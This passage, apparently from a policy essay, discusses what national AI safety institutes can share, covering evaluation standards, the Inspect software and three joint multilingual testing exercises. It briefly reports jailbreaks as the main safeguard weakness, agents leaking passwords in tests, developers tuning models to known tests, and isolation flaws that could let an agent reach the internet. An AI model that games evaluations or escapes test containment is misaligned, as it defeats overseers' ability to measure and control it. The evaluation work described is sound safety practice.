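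The proposal is mainly about cooperation between the American government and American companies, so foreign institutes would benefit only if Washington chose to include them. A centre could even slow sharing if combining a test result with secret intelligence made the whole document classified. To prevent this, it could keep the two separate and write a version for allies at the same time as the secret one, instead of waiting until an ally asks.

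## Information that carries little risk

Most of an institute's day-to-day information doesn't need a secure channel. Low-risk information reveals no company secrets and wouldn't help a rival or a malicious user if it leaked. Thurnherr classified five kinds of information as low-risk, and institutes have since published examples of most of them.

### The five categories

New institutes benefit most from lessons on running an institute, such as how to expand a team, which structures speed up research and which questions remain unanswered. The UK's AI Security Institute has published several such accounts, including *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* and *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. The second reports that the institute tested 16 models in its first year and spent thousands of hours building its tests. If lessons like these leaked, a rival would mainly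 learn how to manage a public research body. Research plans need a little more care, because a list of planned studies can point to a danger that few people have noticed. The agenda that Australia and Canada led for the Network in July 2025 avoided this problem because it covered the well-known risks of AI-generated content, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

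Evaluation standards set out which models to test, how to test them and how to interpret the results. They help both institutes and private testers. A standard works only if people follow it, so it is meant to circulate, and a leak would only make it public sooner. Wide circulation does have a drawback, because a developer can tune a model to do well on a known test. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches can encourage this kind of gaming.

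Risk-management standards describe how to estimate the chance and size of a harm. A leaked standard would show how to make an estimate but would not contain one for any particular model. Two governments might agree that a model would enable 50 more frauds a year and still disagree about whether to allow its release. A shared standard helps them see that they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, not about the evidence. Members of the Network issued a joint statement on risk assessment at its launch in 2024, according to NIST.

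Testing software gives tasks to a model, records what it does and scores the result. Sharing it saves a new team months of programming. If dangerous tasks are left out, the software contains little that would help an attacker, and leading developers already have their own.

Incident definitions specify how much damage counts as an AI incident and what it means for a system to have caused it. Shared definitions would help governments combine their reports. If one country counts only financial losses and another counts any unauthorised action by an AI agent, their totals will differ even if the same things happen in both. A definition contains no information about any particular incident, so a leak would do almost no harm. This category is the least established in practice. The Network's 2026 guidance defines more than 20 terms, but not "AI incident".

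### What the Network's guidance covers

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a 20-page guide to automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It explains to third-party evaluators how to choose an existing test, run it and find errors.

Much of the advice is about fair comparison. Evaluators should score every model by the same rules, but they may give each model different prompts to find out the most it can do. They should start with a small trial, keep full records and check a sample of automated grades against human judgment. They should also record which company hosts the model, because the way a host runs a model can change its performance.

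As a starting point, the guide suggests that evaluators explore with two to five tasks, use 70–80% to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. For the invented hacking test, that could mean 3, 28 and 9 tasks. The final score then comes from fresh tasks, as METR also recommends, but it is less precise. If the model solves about half of the tasks, the standard error is about 17 percentage points with 9 tasks, roughly twice that with all 40. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in a set usually matters more.

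The guide doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret its results, so a partner could follow all of it and still not know whether a model's success on 19 of 40 hacking tasks is cause for concern. It also leaves out attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of what a model tends to do. AI agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, are outside its main scope, although many of its practices apply to them. The guide is safe to publish partly because it avoids the most sensitive tests.

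It also leaves some questions open, such as whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice and what a poorly funded evaluator should do first. France's institute partly answered the second question in a companion article, which AISI summarised. The article advises evaluators to decide what result would change a decision, then run a light test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. Members plan to agree on further practices, especially for testing agents.

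### Inspect and the Engineering Playbook

The UK institute released Inspect, its testing software, in May 2024. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then stopped using its own software, because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its testing platform on Inspect. Several other national institutes also use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

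Software is only part of what a tester needs. The Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, describes the rest of the UK institute's set-up in five layers:

- Evaluate: tests that others can repeat and compare across models
- Isolate: ways to run a test safely, with stronger containment for more dangerous work
- Connect: a link to the companies that supply models, which records use and controls costs
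- Run: the computers, data and applications that researchers work with
- Scale: ways to run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

The playbook links to the code where it is available. A new institute can copy one layer or the whole design, but it still has to find the money, staff and computers.

Apollo Research and METR have adopted Inspect, which supports the view that testing software is useful to share. The low risk rating is also mostly right, although a weakness in a shared program can affect every institute that uses it. The isolation layer deserves the most scrutiny, because a flaw there could let an agent reach the internet during a dangerous test. Publishing the code helps attackers look for such flaws, but it also lets Inspect's more than 240 outside contributors and many other users find them first.

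The UK also has a commercial reason to share Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that if Inspect became the industry standard, British testing firms would have an advantage, because they could hire people who already know it and work with its developers.

### The three joint tests

The Network's joint tests show what members share when the stakes are low. All three were meant mainly to improve testing methods.

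| Exercise | Models | Languages | Subjects | Members known to have run models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of three tests | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Singapore, UK, US |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Safeguards, hacking | Australia, Japan, Singapore, UK |
| July 2025 | Unnamed open-weight and closed models | 9 | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | Australia, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea, UK |

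In the first exercise, experts from the three leading institutes met weekly and used two testing programs, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to see how well they worked together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples in the prompts were in English, so part of the gap may have come from the test.

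The second exercise addressed that problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to defeat safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts, another AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and jailbreaks were the biggest weakness.

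The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It erred most often when a model gave a warning and then helped with the harmful request anyway. People also found faults in the prompts. Canada's reviewers pointed out that one, about infringing copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", made no sense under Canadian law because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Members could share local knowledge like this without revealing anything about how a model works.

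The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave the password out or ask what to do. The two agents passed an average of about 46% and 23% of the tasks on fraud and leaks. These figures probably make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it couldn't complete a harmless task for technical reasons. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed for this reason.

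Some lessons from the third exercise may already be out of date. Seah and colleagues reported that doubling the token limit in the hacking tests, from 2.5 million to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. They warned that stronger models might behave differently, which the UK institute's later hacking tests confirmed.

Using open-weight models kept secrets to a minimum because members could download them without asking a developer for early access. No public report suggests that any member passed on a developer's confidential information. The third exercise included closed models, but the institutes didn't name them. In the second, they named both models but didn't say which scored better. Anyone could download the models and the translated prompts and try to work this out, so leaving it out mostly protected the developers from embarrassment. The exercises therefore provide almost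 no evidence on how institutes would handle an unreleased model.

### Why competing companies would draw the line elsewhere

AI companies that work together on safety also have to decide what they can safely share with competitors. They can compare procedures for risk assessment, outside audits and incident reporting at fairly low risk. Model evaluations, alignment techniques and cybersecurity need more caution. A company that shares an evaluation might alert a rival to an ability that is dangerous but profitable. An alignment technique could improve the rival's product, and details of a company's defences could help a thief.

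This seems to conflict with Thurnherr's list, where evaluation standards are among the safest things to share. Most of the difference comes from the level of detail, since almost every subject is safe to share at one level and sensitive at another.

| Subject | Low-risk version | Version that needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Keep some tasks aside for the final score | The prompts that got a model to break into a network |
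| Risk assessment | How to estimate the chance of misuse | An estimate that a particular model would help terrorists |
| Incidents | What counts as a serious breach | How an intruder reached a developer's weights |
| Cybersecurity | Require two people to approve access to weights | A flaw in the system that checks their approval |
| Alignment | How to measure whether a model follows instructions | An unpublished training method that makes it more useful |

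Thurnherr's tiers reflect the same distinction. Similarly, cybersecurity companies often publish general advice and keep the details for direct exchanges or closed groups.

The risk of sharing information also depends on who shares it and with whom. Suppose a new model can complete a week of programming work unaided. If the developer tells another company, it gives a competitor useful information about its product. If an institute tells a foreign institute, the recipient has no product to improve, but the sender may have broken a promise to the developer. General advice about sample sizes causes neither problem, so both companies and institutes can share it.

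### Three hard cases

A standard can become so specific that it reveals a method. "Give the model suitable tools and record which ones" is a standard, but step-by-step instructions for getting a model to break into a power company are an attack manual, whatever the title. An institute can check a text by applying it to a harmless subject such as accounting. If the advice still makes sense, it is probably a general method and can usually go to every member. If it works only for the dangerous subject, the institute should put it in a separate annex with fewer recipients. This check doesn't detect capability spillover.

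Software may contain sensitive tasks, but the February 2025 exercise shows that institutes can keep the two separate. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), France contributed an internal hacking test of 13,000 prompts, which the UK ran ten times using Inspect. Anyone could download Inspect, but France could decide who received its prompts. Before publishing such software, an institute should check its examples, saved records and earlier versions, because deleting a file from the latest version doesn't remove it from older copies. ISED suggests explaining how a sensitive dataset was made and, where possible, sharing invented examples instead of real ones.

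An incident definition can also expose secrets if it uses a real breach as an example. A real case might be better than an invented one for settling whether "unauthorised access to model weights" includes an employee who opened the wrong folder. But if the example names the company and explains how the employee got in, the document belongs with the cyber-incident reports that Thurnherr would withhold. Drafters could use a breach that is already public, such as the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, or change the details. Changing the details may remove the fact that made the case difficult, so a small group might need to discuss the original in private before publishing the rule it agreed on.

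### Is low-risk information worth sharing?

A sceptic could say that this information is safe to share only because it is of little use, since a document that wouldn't help a rival or criminal may not help a partner either.

Information that carries little risk can still be valuable, because testers need to know whether two scores are comparable, while attackers need one attempt to succeed. The correction to Singapore's mathematics score in the first joint exercise was useless to an attacker but essential to anyone comparing the three institutes' results. Apollo Research's decision to replace its own software is further evidence that harmless tools can be valuable.

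The sceptic's stronger point is that advice and software don't give partners early access to a model or computers to run it on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya progressed from grading answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks about fraud, but there is no record of it running a model. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, as far as the public record shows, no computing resources of its own. In the third exercise, automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan team was well placed to notice errors but had little control over the tools that made them.

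Money doesn't fully explain this division of work, since Canada has no documented model runs either. Both countries may have preferred their roles. The number of members known to have run models rose from three in the first exercise to four in the second and six in the third, even though the United States had dropped out by then. Common software and practice may have contributed to the increase, but so may growing budgets.

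Defenders of low-risk sharing reply that common methods make more sensitive exchanges possible later. One reason is trust, which Thurnherr expects practical cooperation to build. Also, if two institutes already use the same software and record their tests the same way, one can send the other an urgent result without first spending a week explaining how to read it. Because members had agreed on Inspect and on prompts in advance, the second exercise's hacking tests were quicker to review than the first exercise's results. Three months after working only with public tests, members were also using France's internal test.

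The closest partners, Britain and the United States, however, agreed to share access to models before the Network existed, and they published their first joint results in the same week as its first meeting. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the description of their work as "separate but complementary tests", so they didn't need identical methods to exchange sensitive findings. They already had a long intelligence alliance and leading developers willing to take part.

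Britain deepened its partnership with Australia in May 2026, after the two institutes had worked together on joint tests. That fits the idea that low-risk cooperation leads to more, but Australia also belongs to the Five Eyes, so the tests may have made little difference. Common methods make a sensitive exchange easier and less prone to error, and that alone justifies the modest effort of low-risk sharing. Whether a sensitive exchange happens at all depends largely on political trust and developers' consent. If Japan or Kenya took part in a joint test of an unreleased model, that would be much better evidence that low-risk sharing also builds trust.
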